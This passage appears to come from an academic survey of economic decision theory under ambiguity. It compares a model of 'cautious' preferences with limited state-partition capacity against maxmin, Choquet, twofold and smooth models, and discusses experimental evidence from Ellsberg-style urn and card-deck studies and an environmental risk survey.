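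Suppose a cautious person treats the four colours as equally likely states and has utility linear in money. With capacity 2, she has to merge red and green and values each bet at 47.50. The even mixture is worth 100 on either colour, so she values it at 50. She would pay 2.50 more for the mixture than for either bet because it removes the need to tell red from green. With capacity 3, she understands both bets and values all three prospects at 50.

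The preferences that Hartmann and Kauffeldt study also satisfy David Schmeidler's Comonotonic Independence axiom. It requires that if f is strictly better than g, mixing each with a third act h keeps the strict ranking as long as the three acts are pairwise comonotonic. Schmeidler argued that arbitrary mixing may produce much finer acts than the originals, whereas comonotonic mixing changes little.

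Valenzuela-Stookey doubts that comonotonicity is enough to guarantee this, and gives an example. Act f pays 2 if ω is below ½ and 4 otherwise, and act g pays 1 if ω is below ⅔ and 6 otherwise. If ω is uniform, f is worth 3 and g about 2.67. Comonotonic Independence, with h = g, then requires an even mixture of f and g to be strictly better than g. The mixture pays 1.5 below ½, 2.5 from ½ to ⅔, and 5 above that. With capacity 2, its best lower bound pays 1.5 below ⅔ and 5 above, which is also worth about 2.67. The decision maker is therefore indifferent between the mixture and g, which violates the axiom.

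### From one set of priors to many

One can write the cautious value in the language of multiple priors. For a partition τ, let C(τ) be the set of all probabilities that agree with P on every cell of τ and give zero to every event that P gives zero. Inside a cell they may distribute the probability in any way. Then

L(f) = max over τ of [ min { Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) : p in C(τ) } ],

where τ ranges over the partitions with at most N cells. To minimise expected utility within C(τ), one moves all the probability of each cell T onto the states in T where f is worst. The minimum is therefore Σ P(T) · (lowest payoff of f on T), and the best partition gives L(f). Valenzuela-Stookey states the value as a maximum over partitions in a footnote. The rewriting with priors follows directly.

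A cautious person values any one act as some maxmin person would, but the matching maxmin person can differ across acts. With capacity 2 and a uniform prior on the composition of Ellsberg's urn, the best cut for the bet on red is at 50 red balls. The cautious person values this bet at about 0.252, as would a maxmin person who knows only that the urn holds at least 50 red balls with probability 51/101. But that maxmin person would assign zero value to a bet that the urn holds at least 75 red balls, because this event has probability zero under one of her priors. The cautious person moves her cut to 75 and values the bet at 26/101, or about 0.257.

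The table shows the same thing for the acts above, with ω uniform and capacity 2. In the two middle columns, the person can make only one cut, always in the same place, so she is a maxmin decision maker.

| Act | Cut always at ½ | Cut always at ¾ | Best cut for each act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays ω | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Pays 1 − ω | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Even mixture of these two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
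| f | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| g | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture of f and g | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Each middle column satisfies Uncertainty Aversion. The last column does not, because f and g reach their full value only with different cuts.

The formula also works with collections of partitions other than those with at most N cells. Saponara's *Revealed reasoning* (2022) models a person who cannot consider every state at once and may use a different partition for each act. According to Valenzuela-Stookey, this person values an act at the best act that lies below it and fits some partition in their collection, which is the cautious rule with a different collection. Saponara's axioms impose a richness condition that the set of all N-cell partitions sometimes fails, so neither model contains the other.

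Partitions also matter in David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's 2010 model, but there they come from how someone describes the states to the decision maker, and her beliefs change with the description. A cautious person has the same P under every description.

### Optimism and Pessimism

In *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022) study the same max-min formula with any collection of sets of priors. They interpret it as a game between two forces in one person's mind. Optimism picks a set of priors from the collection to make the act look as good as possible, and Pessimism then picks the worst prior in that set. They prove that the formula covers every preference that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than Uncertainty Aversion. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Xia (2020) proves a similar theorem that allows infinitely many states.

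Cautious preferences belong to this class. They satisfy certainty-independence because mixing an act with a constant rescales its payoffs without changing the best partition. In the game, Optimism chooses which N cells to track, and Pessimism assumes the worst within each cell. A higher capacity gives Optimism more partitions to choose from. Xia shows that giving the optimistic first mover more options reduces ambiguity aversion, which is consistent with the fact that a higher capacity never lowers a cautious person's value for an act.

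The general class allows strong ambiguity seeking, so Nakamura and Yanagita add a mild restriction. Weak Uncertainty Aversion requires a person to like the mixture of two equally good acts only when the mixture is constant, as when bets on red and black cancel out. They prove that, together with the other axioms, it gives the representation

V(f) = min { max over C of min over p in C, min over C of max over p in C },

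where C is a set in the collection, p is a prior in C, and both parts evaluate the expected utility of f under p. In the second part, Pessimism moves first and Optimism replies. The decision maker considers both games and takes the lower value.

Cautious preferences satisfy Weak Uncertainty Aversion because a constant mixture is N-simple, so N-Ambiguity Aversion applies. In the representation, the first game, with the collection of sets C(τ), gives the simple lower bound L(f). In the second game, Optimism moves the probability of each cell to its best states, and Pessimism chooses the partition that limits how much this raises the value. This gives the simple upper bound U(f), which is never below L(f).

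Reckless preferences fail the axiom. For example, a reckless person with capacity 2 values the acts that pay ω and 1 − ω at ¾ each, but values their equal mixture, which always pays ½, at only ½.

Chandrasekher and colleagues showed that Weak Uncertainty Aversion forces any two sets in the collection to overlap. For cautious preferences, all the sets contain P, which separates these preferences from most other members of the class. Someone who does not apply the same probability measure to all simple bets can be a dual-self decision maker but not a cautious one.

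Nakamura and Yanagita also extend the two-ranking method of Gilboa and colleagues. They start from a more general justified ranking, which may be intransitive as well as incomplete, and derive their representation from modified versions of Consistency and Caution. When the justified ranking is Bewley's, they get maxmin expected utility, as Gilboa and colleagues do.

### Weights on events

Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, replaces the probability of each event E with a weight v(E). Larger events have at least as much weight, but the weights need not add up. If an act pays x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ in utility, its value is

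V(f) = x₁ + Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) · v(f pays at least xᵢ), for i from 2 to n.

The literature calls v a capacity, a term unrelated to the capacity N. If the states are the colours drawn from Ellsberg's unknown urn and v(red) = v(black) = 0.4, a bet on either colour is worth 0.4, while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5. Xia notes, citing Schmeidler, that these preferences satisfy Uncertainty Aversion exactly when v is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. *Propensity for hedging and ambiguity aversion* characterises weaker tastes for hedging in terms of the weights.

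In the Choquet model, the weights come entirely from bets on events, because the value V of a bet on E with prizes 0 and 1 is v(E). A cautious person values every such bet at P(E). If she followed the Choquet formula, her weights would be ordinary probabilities, and she would maximise expected utility and value the act that pays ω in state ω at ½. With capacity N = 2, she values it at ¼, so the two models overlap only in expected utility. A cautious person shows ambiguity aversion only in acts with more than N values, whereas a Choquet person's ambiguity aversion appears in simple bets and carries over to complicated acts.

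Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2014 model also attributes the difficulty to events, though it resembles Simple Bounds more closely. As Valenzuela-Stookey describes it, the decision maker understands a collection of "ideal" events that is closed under unions and complements. She bounds other acts from above and below with acts that depend only on ideal events, and combines the bounds into a complete ranking.

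Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red. If only red, "blue or green" and the trivial events are ideal in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a bet on blue has a lower bracket that never pays and an upper bracket that pays on "blue or green", so its value lies between 0 and ⅔. A cautious person who takes the colours as states values the bet exactly. But if an act pays a different amount on each of 101 ideal events, the person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model values it exactly, while a cautious person with a capacity below 101 does not. The models also treat mixtures differently. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a mixture of two acts that depend only on ideal events also depends only on ideal events, so it is never harder to understand than its parts.

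### Comparing a worst case with a best case

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, propose an incomplete ranking that closely resembles Simple Bounds. The decision maker prefers f to g only if the lowest expected utility of f over a set of priors C exceeds the highest expected utility of g over a set D. On one reading, g is the status quo, and she gives it up only if f is better even on the least favourable comparison. Simple Bounds preferences also compare a pessimistic value of f with an optimistic value of g. According to Valenzuela-Stookey, one obtains them from the twofold model by letting the sets depend on the acts. The sets C(τ) above depend on the acts in this way, although state-by-state dominance still needs its own clause.

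Twofold and Simple Bounds preferences treat dominance differently. Suppose C and D both contain every prior under which the average state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The act that pays ω then has expected utilities from 0.25 to 0.75. The act that pays ω − 0.1 is worse in every state and has expected utilities from 0.15 to 0.65. Twofold preferences do not rank the two acts, because the first act's lowest expected utility, 0.25, is below the second's highest, 0.65. Simple Bounds preferences rank the first act above the second.

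Echenique and colleagues prove that a twofold preference respects dominance only if it reduces to subjective expected utility. They regard this as a strength of their model, which describes someone who knows what range of payoffs an act can produce but cannot trace the payoffs state by state. They apply the model, for example, to the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value does at least as well as overbidding, whatever the others do, but a person may still overbid if she evaluates each bid under a different scenario, as if bidding more aggressively made her rivals bid less.

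They also show that the method of Gilboa and colleagues derives maxmin expected utility from a twofold preference. Caution uses only comparisons between an act and a constant, so how a person compares two uncertain acts does not affect her completion. With the same set of priors, Bewley's ranking and the twofold ranking make essentially the same comparisons with constants, so they lead to the same complete ranking. In Simple Bounds, the comparisons with constants depend on partitions, which is enough to give a different result.

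Both models leave many acts unranked. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024), the decision maker ranks f above g if both the lowest and the highest expected utilities of f are at least as high as those of g. Completing this ranking gives the α-maxmin rule, and α is unique if the original ranking is incomplete.

One could do the same with simple bounds, ranking f above g when L(f) ≥ L(g) and U(f) ≥ U(g). This would keep every comparison in Simple Bounds preferences and add many more. For example, a person with capacity 2 would now prefer the act that pays ω to the one that pays slightly more in a few very bad states and ω − 0.1 otherwise, because both bounds of the first act are about 0.1 higher. However, Uniform Comparability would fail, since no simple acts fit between these two. A theorem like Bardier and colleagues'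 would also supply the axioms that the weighted rule a · L(f) + (1 − a) · U(f) lacks.

### Evidence on hedging and ambiguity seeking

Nakamura and Yanagita weaken Uncertainty Aversion because laboratory studies find that people who usually avoid ambiguity sometimes seek it, particularly in bets on unlikely events. Cautious preferences also violate the axiom, but they do not explain this evidence, because a cautious person never values an act above its expected utility under her own prior. For example, if an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions and she treats the colours alike, she will never prefer a bet on one colour to a known 10 percent chance of the same prize.

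Under the weighted rule, with capacity 2 and a weight of 0.7 on the lower bound, a person values the uniform act below its expected utility. But she values the act that pays 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at 0.26, slightly above its expected utility of 0.25. The rule produces aversion for a symmetric act and attraction for one that usually pays nothing, so replacing Caution with it would bring the model closer to the experiments.

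Direct evidence on hedging comes from experiments that ask for many decisions and pay for one at random. A person who bets on red in one question and black in another is then hedged without having asked to be. Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li found in *Randomize at your own Risk* (2022) that random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion and that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their decisions as a single package. Both maxmin and cautious preferences predict this for bets on red and black, since people with either kind of preference benefit from mixing those bets. Only people with maxmin preferences would benefit from mixing bets on the composition of the urn.

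### Evidence on dominance

Monotonicity is an axiom of maxmin, Choquet, Bewley and cautious preferences. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested it with a small change to Ellsberg's design. A known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and an unknown urn held 100 balls that were green or yellow. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow for a $10 prize. Before betting, they would see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn, and they had to say in advance which color they would bet on after each of the four possible results.

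The most common plan, chosen by 13 of the 27 subjects, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. A better plan is to bet on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. Those two results are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so these bets together win half the time, while white wins 49 percent of the time. Eighteen subjects chose a plan that some other plan beats for every mixed composition of the urn. A similar share of subjects prefer the known urn in ordinary Ellsberg experiments.

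With 27 subjects, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of dominated choices is wide, from 46 to 83 percent. The stakes were also small. If ω is the proportion of green balls, the common plan lowers the chance of winning by 0.02 · ω(1 − ω), which is at most half a percentage point, or 5 cents. But small stakes do not explain why so many subjects made the same mistake. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said that they would also have bet on white without any draws. Only 2 of the 9 whose plans fitted expected utility said the same. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that a model of Ellsberg's choices should also explain these choices.

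Cautious preferences as they stand cannot explain the choice of a dominated plan, because a cautious person always prefers the better plan, though only slightly. She would bet on white if she treated each mixed draw as a separate problem. With capacity 2 and a uniform prior over compositions, a bet on green after a mixed draw is worth only about 0.26 to her, against 0.49 for white. But she would then have to overlook that two bets in one plan offset each other, and the model assumes that she knows what every plan pays in every state. The twofold model avoids this problem because it need not rank a dominated plan below the plan that dominates it.

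Kuzmics and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Yang and Yao. Subjects chose between a known 50–50 urn and an unknown one, then drew two balls with replacement from the chosen urn. They won a prize if the first ball was white and another of the same size if the second was red. The average payment is the same for every composition, and an uneven urn makes the total payment less variable. A risk-averse person should therefore choose the unknown urn, however much she dislikes ambiguity. Between 27 and 52 percent of subjects, depending on the treatment, violated the predictions of the monotone models.

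### Fifty portfolios per person

A 2014 experiment by David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv gives much richer data on individuals. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at varying prices. Each asset paid off in a different one of three states. State 2 had a known probability of ⅓, and subjects knew only that states 1 and 3 together had probability ⅔. Someone who dislikes ambiguity can avoid it by buying equal amounts of assets 1 and 3.

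In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data without assuming a particular utility function. For each subject and model, they calculated a score between 0 and 1, the largest fraction of every budget at which the choices no longer contradict the model. A score of 0.95 means that inconsistent choices waste up to 5 percent of the budget. The table lists the four sets of assumptions from most to least restrictive, except that neither of the middle two contains the other.

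| Model | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Kinked rule, which includes maxmin and Choquet | 39.6% |
| Any rule that respects one uniform prior | 44.8% |
| Any rule that treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects the known odds | 68.2% |

The last row sets an upper limit for multiple-prior models in this experiment, including the smooth model. Flexibility alone does not explain its advantage, because simulated subjects who chose at random, subject to the same level of consistency with a uniform prior, gained less from the extra freedom than real subjects did. The kinked rule fitted 42.9 percent of subjects better than any uniform-prior rule, the reverse held for 44.8 percent, and the rest were tied.

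Dembo and colleagues did not test cautious preferences, but one can work out where they belong. This depends on what counts as a state.

Suppose first that the states are the three named in the experiment, each with probability ⅓. A portfolio then has at most three values. With capacity 3 or more, a cautious person maximises expected utility. With capacity 2, she always buys equal amounts of at least two assets. If all three holdings differed, she could replace the portfolio with its simple lower bound, which costs less and is worth just as much to her, and spend the savings on all three assets. Her rule respects a uniform prior, so its score cannot exceed the one in the third row.

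It also treats every pair of assets alike, whereas the subjects tended to equalise assets 1 and 3 more than other pairs. One subject equalised all the pairs, which looks like a capacity of 2. But even for this subject, no rule with a uniform prior scored much above expected utility's 0.75, while the kinked rule scored 0.85.

Now let the state be the unknown probability of state 1, and suppose the person thinks every value from 0 to ⅔ equally likely. The expected utility of a portfolio is then a straight line in this probability, so its value follows from that of the act that pays ω, which is worth (N − 1)/(2N). If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of the three assets, she values the portfolio at

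⅓ · u(x₂) + ⅔ · [α · u(smaller of x₁ and x₃) + (1 − α) · u(larger of x₁ and x₃)], with α = ½ + 1/(2N).

This is exactly the kinked rule. Maxmin expected utility gives the same formula when its set of priors treats states 1 and 3 alike. So the experiment cannot distinguish a cautious person from a maxmin one, although its results narrow the range of possible capacities. The formula gives α = 0.75 for capacity 2, 0.67 for capacity 3, 0.625 for capacity 4 and 0.55 for capacity 10. In the reanalysis, the best-fitting α was below 0.65 for nearly all subjects, with a median slightly above ½. If subjects held uniform beliefs, nearly all must have had a capacity of at least 4.

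Narrower beliefs weaken this conclusion. A person with capacity 2 who thinks the probability of state 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/6 and ½ also has α = 0.625. The estimates also lean towards ½ because Dembo and colleagues chose the value nearest to ½ whenever several fitted equally well.

The data also bear on whether people can rank complicated acts at all. With three assets, one can detect pairs of choices that no complete ranking allows. All but 20 of the 154 subjects made at least one such pair, and the median subject made four. The median was also four in a parallel experiment with 168 subjects who knew all the odds, so the inconsistencies do not come from ambiguity and do not favour an incomplete ranking such as Simple Bounds.

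An experiment that separates cautious preferences from maxmin needs acts that do not all vary linearly with the same unknown. The acts f and g would work if ω were the unknown proportion of red balls in an urn. Subjects would price a bet that pays when the proportion is at least ½, a bet with twice the prize that pays when it is at least ¾, and an even mixture of the two. In a maxmin model, the utility of the mixture is at least the average of the two bets' utilities, whereas a cautious person with capacity 2 would value the mixture below that average.

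## Bets on partly unknown decks: predictions and experimental results

Valenzuela-Stookey argues that his model can explain some experimental findings that other models of ambiguity aversion cannot. His main example is a set of bets on decks of cards, where each bet either wins or loses. Under axiom C0, a person can value any two-valued act exactly, so it is not obvious why she would be cautious about these bets. Whether she is cautious depends on how the states are defined.

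### Colours or compositions

A bet on red pays 1 unit of utility if a card drawn from a deck of 100 red and black cards, in unknown proportion, is red. If the states are the two colours, the bet pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so a person of any capacity understands it and values it at P(red). She values the bet on black at 1 − P(red), so the two bets cannot both be worth less than ½, but Ellsberg's pattern requires that they are. Adding more colours would not produce the pattern, because a bet on one colour out of ten still has two possible payoffs.

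Now suppose that the states are the possible compositions of the deck. Each composition gives a known chance of winning, so the bet takes 101 values, like the bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn. With capacity 2 and equally likely compositions, a cautious person again values it at about 0.25, and she gives the bet on black the same value. The known deck has only one composition, so a bet on it is a constant act worth ½. She therefore prefers it to either bet on the unknown deck, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

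The pattern disappears again if each state specifies both the composition and the colour of the card, because the bet then has only two possible payoffs, 1 if the card is red and 0 otherwise. The pattern appears only if the states describe the composition alone and the draw is part of the outcome, as a lottery with known odds. Valenzuela-Stookey adopts this description, following Uzi Segal's 1987 model and the smooth model, which also treat a bet on an unknown urn as having two stages.

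The model assumes that the person considers all 101 compositions and then fails to average over them. This is a strong assumption for a theory of complexity, because she could instead think about colours, notice that she has no reason to favour either, and price the bet at ½ without considering the compositions. The axioms take the states as given and do not imply that she describes them as compositions, so an experimenter who estimates her capacity from urn bets has to assume it. One defence is that she thinks about the composition because that is what she is ignorant about.

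### Three kinds of partly unknown deck

Chew, Miao and Zhong (2017), in *Supplement to "Partial Ambiguity"*, study three kinds of 100-card deck whose composition subjects know only in part. In an interval deck, the share of red cards lies anywhere between a and 1 − a. In a disjoint deck, it lies between 0 and b or between 1 − b and 1. In a two-point deck, it is exactly a or exactly 1 − a. An interval deck approaches the fully unknown deck as a falls to 0, and a disjoint deck does so as b rises to ½.

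The predictions below are worked examples that assume the person treats all the compositions she has not ruled out as equally likely and has a capacity of 2.

For an interval deck, the best simple lower bound pays a when the share is below ½ and ½ otherwise. It is worth a/2 + ¼, so the ambiguity premium is ½ − (a/2 + ¼) = (1 − 2a)/4.

For a disjoint deck, the best cut is at the gap between the low and high blocks. The lower bound then pays 0 on the low block and 1 − b on the high block, so it is worth (1 − b)/2 and the premium is b/2.

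A bet on a two-point deck has only two values, so she understands it and values it at ½. The premium is zero, as it would be for any larger capacity.

Maxmin expected utility requires a set of priors for each deck. If the set contains every probability distribution over the admissible compositions, the decision maker values the bet as if the deck had the worst of those compositions. The cautious formula would give the same value with a capacity of 1, but C0 rules out that capacity.

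In the smooth model with a concave φ, moving weight from the middle compositions to the extreme ones makes the bet worse.

| Possible shares of red | Cautious, capacity 2 | Maxmin over all compositions | Smooth, concave φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from a to 1 − a | (1 − 2a)/4 | ½ − a | Premium grows as the range widens |
| 0 to b, or 1 − b to 1 | b/2 | ½ | Premium grows as b shrinks |
| Exactly a or 1 − a | 0 | ½ − a | Premium grows as the shares move apart |

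The disjoint decks separate the models best. Suppose a person faces a fully unknown deck and then learns that the middle compositions are impossible. A cautious person values the bet more, because fewer values remain between the ends. A maxmin person who considers every admissible composition values it the same, because the worst case is still a deck with no red cards. A person with smooth preferences values it less. *What is partial ambiguity?* (2021) argues more generally that partial ambiguity can be less desirable than full ambiguity, even for someone averse to ambiguity.

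Suppose a person does not regard all compositions as equally likely, but thinks a fair coin decided the colour of each card separately. She is then about 95 percent sure that the fully unknown deck holds between 40 and 60 red cards. With the square root as φ, the smooth model gives a premium of about 0.001. But a cautious person with capacity 2 values the bet at about 0.40, a premium of about 0.10. A deck with no red cards is nearly impossible but not null, so the lower of her two values has to be zero, and she sets her cut at about 42 red cards. A person can therefore have a large cautious premium without having vague beliefs about the deck.

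The two-point prediction is the most robust because it does not depend on the capacity and requires only that the prior be symmetric between the colours. Chew and colleagues checked for this symmetry by offering 39 subjects slightly unequal prizes on the two colours. Only 13 to 15 percent favoured one colour, depending on the deck.

### Results for five decks

The main experiment had 188 subjects and used the known deck and five partly or wholly unknown ones. The experimenters measured the certainty equivalent of each bet with a price list, in which the subject chose between the bet and a series of rising sure amounts. They recorded how many times the subject chose the bet before switching to the money. The mean for the known deck was 7.89. The last column of the table shows how many list steps lower the mean was for each other deck. The smooth column uses φ(x) = √x.

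| Red cards in the deck | Cautious premium | Maxmin premium | Smooth premium | Observed shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 75 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 1.54 |
| 0 to 25, or 75 to 100 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.098 | 2.05 |
| 25 or 75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 1.78 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 2.20 |
| 0 or 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Steps on a price list do not translate directly into utility, so the table is mainly useful for comparing the order of the decks and the rough proportions between them.

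A follow-up experiment used 15 decks to get finer gradations. The experimenters recruited 112 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore and analysed data from 106, excluding six who switched back and forth in some tasks. A correct bet paid 40 Singapore dollars, about 30 US dollars, and an incorrect one paid nothing. The experimenters paid each subject for one of their 150 choices, picked at random, plus a 5-dollar fee for turning up. Of the 106 subjects, 58.5 percent valued the known deck above the fully unknown one, 31.1 percent valued them equally and 10.4 percent preferred the unknown deck.

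**Interval decks.** Subjects valued the bet less as the range of compositions widened. In the follow-up, this trend was significant at the 0.1 percent level. The values of 25 subjects fell or stayed level at every step, 20 subjects gave the same value throughout, and nobody's values rose. In the main experiment, the corresponding numbers were 79, 49 and 12.

All three models predict this direction, but they differ on size. Caution and maxmin make the same prediction: the deck with 25 to 75 red cards has exactly half the premium of the fully unknown deck, because it is equivalent to 50 known cards mixed with 50 unknown ones. The smooth model with a square root predicts only 20 percent. The observed proportion was about 70 percent.

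**Disjoint decks.** These results fit the cautious model well. The mean value was 7.12 for the deck with either 0 or 100 red cards. It fell to 5.84 when the experimenters allowed 0 to 25 or 75 to 100 red cards, and to 5.69 when they allowed any number. The follow-up found the same downward trend, again significant at the 0.1 percent level. The smooth model predicts a rise, and maxmin over all compositions predicts no change.

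The fully unknown deck also had a lower mean than either of the two decks that split its compositions between them, one with 25 to 75 red cards and a disjoint one with 0 to 25 or 75 to 100. This is impossible in the smooth model if all compositions have equal weight, since the value of the whole deck is then essentially the average of the values of the two parts. A cautious person with capacity 2 values the whole deck at 0.25 and each part at 0.375, because her single cut has more variation to cover in the whole deck. However, the mean for the fully unknown deck was only 0.15 steps below the mean for the disjoint deck.

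The sizes of the steps fit caution less well. With capacity 2, values should fall as much from the 0-or-100 deck to the disjoint deck as from the disjoint deck to the fully unknown deck. In the data, the first step accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total fall. In the main experiment, values fell across the disjoint decks for 50 subjects, rose for 33 and stayed constant for 57.

**Two-point decks.** The cautious model wrongly predicts that the deck with 25 or 75 red cards is worth as much as the known deck. Of the 188 subjects, 94 valued it below the known deck, 70 valued it equally and 24 valued it more. On average, subjects valued it even less than the deck with anywhere from 25 to 75 red cards, which has 51 possible compositions instead of two.

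The indifferent subjects were not necessarily cautious either. Forty of the 188 subjects were neutral towards ambiguity on every deck, so at most 30 of the other 148 were indifferent between this deck and the known one. Any cautious person with a capacity below 51 should be in that group.

The deck with 0 or 100 red cards is closer to the prediction. Its shortfall was the smallest of the five, and 80 subjects valued it the same as the known deck. But 74 valued it less and 34 valued it more, so the average premium was not zero. In the follow-up, the value of the two-point decks fell as the two possible shares of red cards moved apart, up to the deck with 10 or 90 red cards, and then rose for the deck with 0 or 100. This rise was significant at the 0.1 percent level. According to the supplement, the deck with 10 or 90 red cards did not differ significantly from the known deck. That is hard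 to reconcile with the falling trend and may be an error for the deck with 0 or 100.

Maxmin over all compositions predicts the same premium for the deck with 25 or 75 red cards as for the interval deck with the same endpoints, which fits the results quite well. It is least accurate for the deck with 0 or 100 red cards, which it ranks among the worst. The smooth model predicts the initial fall but not the recovery, and with a square-root function it ranks the deck with 0 or 100 red cards as by far the worst.

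A maxmin model can avoid some of these failures by using a different set of priors for each deck. If a person puts the chance of an all-red deck between 0.4 and 0.6, the premium on the deck with 0 or 100 red cards is only 0.1. Chew and colleagues note that this flexibility lets maxmin account for a wide range of ambiguity-averse behaviour. The cautious model cannot be adjusted this way on the two-point decks, because a symmetric prior fixes both premiums at zero. Neither model can explain why 10 to 18 percent of the main sample, depending on the deck, preferred an unknown deck to the known one.

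### Why the recovery matters

The two-point results also raise a problem that does not depend on capacity. A bet on the deck with 25 or 75 red cards is an even mixture of a bet on the known deck and a bet on the deck with 0 or 100 red cards. If the second deck is all red, the mixture wins with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 0.75, and if it is all black, the mixture wins with probability 0.25. A bet on the known deck is a constant act, so under certainty-independence the value of the mixture must lie between the values of the two bets.

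The mean value was 6.11 for the deck with 25 or 75 red cards, lower than for both the deck with 0 or 100 (7.12) and the known deck (7.89). This conflicts with certainty-independence, and choosing another capacity or replacing Caution with a weighted rule does not help, because all of these rules satisfy that axiom. The conflict extends to maxmin and α-maxmin if the person holds the same beliefs about "all red or all black" in both decks. These are average values, and some individuals do satisfy the axiom, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

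Chew and colleagues derive the fall and recovery from recursive rank-dependent utility. In this model, a person distorts the probabilities at each of the two stages, giving more weight to bad results. A bet with a known chance p of winning is worth f(p), where f is increasing and convex, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The person applies f again to the probabilities of the deck's possible compositions. If two compositions are equally likely, the better one receives weight f(½) and the worse one 1 − f(½).

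Take f(p) = p² as an example:

The known deck is worth f(½) = 0.25.

The deck with 25 or 75 red cards is worth ¾ · 0.0625 + ¼ · 0.5625 = 0.1875.

The deck with 0 or 100 red cards is worth ¾ · 0 + ¼ · 1 = 0.25.

The deck with 0 or 100 red cards is as good as the known deck because learning its composition also reveals the colour, so the bettor distorts the odds only once. In the deck with 25 or 75 red cards, she distorts them twice. The same f gives 0.1875 for both the interval deck and the disjoint deck, and about 0.167 for the fully unknown deck. The fully unknown deck is therefore worst, the 25-or-75, interval and disjoint decks are in the middle, and the 0-or-100 deck is best, which is close to the observed order.

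Not everyone behaves like this. Chew and colleagues sorted 127 subjects into types by their choices on the unknown decks. Of these, 58 fitted recursive rank-dependent utility, 48 fitted recursive expected utility (the family that includes the smooth model), and 21 fitted neither. The split depended on which bets the subjects saw first.

### A deck for measuring capacity

These experiments are not well suited to estimating a capacity, because the decks have either two possible compositions or more than twenty. The narrowest interval deck in the follow-up has 40 to 60 red cards, which makes 21 compositions, and the narrowest disjoint deck has 22. If people have a capacity of, say, 4 or 7, these experiments can't identify the number of compositions at which they begin to have difficulty.

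A better design would keep the extremes at 0 and 100 and add compositions between them one at a time. If the experimenter announces that the deck holds 0, 50 or 100 red cards, a person with capacity 2 has to merge two of the three values. With equally likely compositions, her premium rises to 0.167, from 0 when only the extremes are possible. With five evenly spaced compositions, it is 0.2. A person with capacity 3 has no premium with three compositions but has one with five.

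The smooth model predicts the opposite trend, because adding intermediate compositions reduces the spread of possible winning probabilities. With a square root as φ, the premium falls from 0.25 with two compositions to 0.18 with three and 0.12 with five. Maxmin over all compositions gives a premium of 0.5 in all three cases.

In the cautious model, the distance between possible compositions matters as well as their number. With capacity 2, the deck with 0, 50 or 100 red cards has a larger premium than the deck with 25 to 75, although it has only 3 possible compositions to the other's 51. Valenzuela-Stookey describes the finding of Chew et al. as aversion to increases in the number of possible compositions, which he equates with the size of the state space, but this is too simple a summary of his model.

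### Two studies that disagree

Outside the laboratory, ambiguity often comes from conflicting evidence. In *Bayesian Decisions with Ambiguous Belief Aversion*, Viscusi and Magat (1992) surveyed 646 adults about environmental health risks. Valenzuela-Stookey cites the article and the deck experiments as evidence that ambiguity aversion increases with the range of uncertain outcomes.

The survey took place at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. A computer asked each respondent to imagine having to move to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease, either a nerve disease or lymph cancer. Two scientific studies had given different estimates of the risk in Area A, while the risk in Area B was known. The computer changed the risk in Area B until the respondent found the two areas equally good. *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber,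 1991) reports the average answers from the same survey.

The two estimates for nerve disease always averaged 175 cases per million, so a respondent who gave the studies equal weight and was neutral towards ambiguity would answer 175. The table shows the answers when the survey did not say which study was more recent.

| Estimates, in the order shown | Respondents | Mean answer | Standard error |
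|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 200 | 65 | 178.4 | 1.2 |
| 200, 150 | 20 | 177.9 | 2.7 |
| 110, 240 | 58 | 191.1 | 4.0 |
| 240, 110 | 29 | 170.4 | 5.8 |

Respondents gave more weight to the estimate they saw last, especially when the two were far apart. Averaging over the two orders removes most of this effect. The averages exceed 175 by about 3.1 cases (standard error about 1.5) for the narrow pair and 5.7 (standard error about 3.5) for the wide pair, so the means alone are weak evidence that aversion grows with the spread.

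The published conclusion rests on a regression that uses all the respondents. The earlier version, which Viscusi and Magat (1991), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication*, submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency, sets out the equation:

assessed risk = constant + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + c₁R + c₂R²

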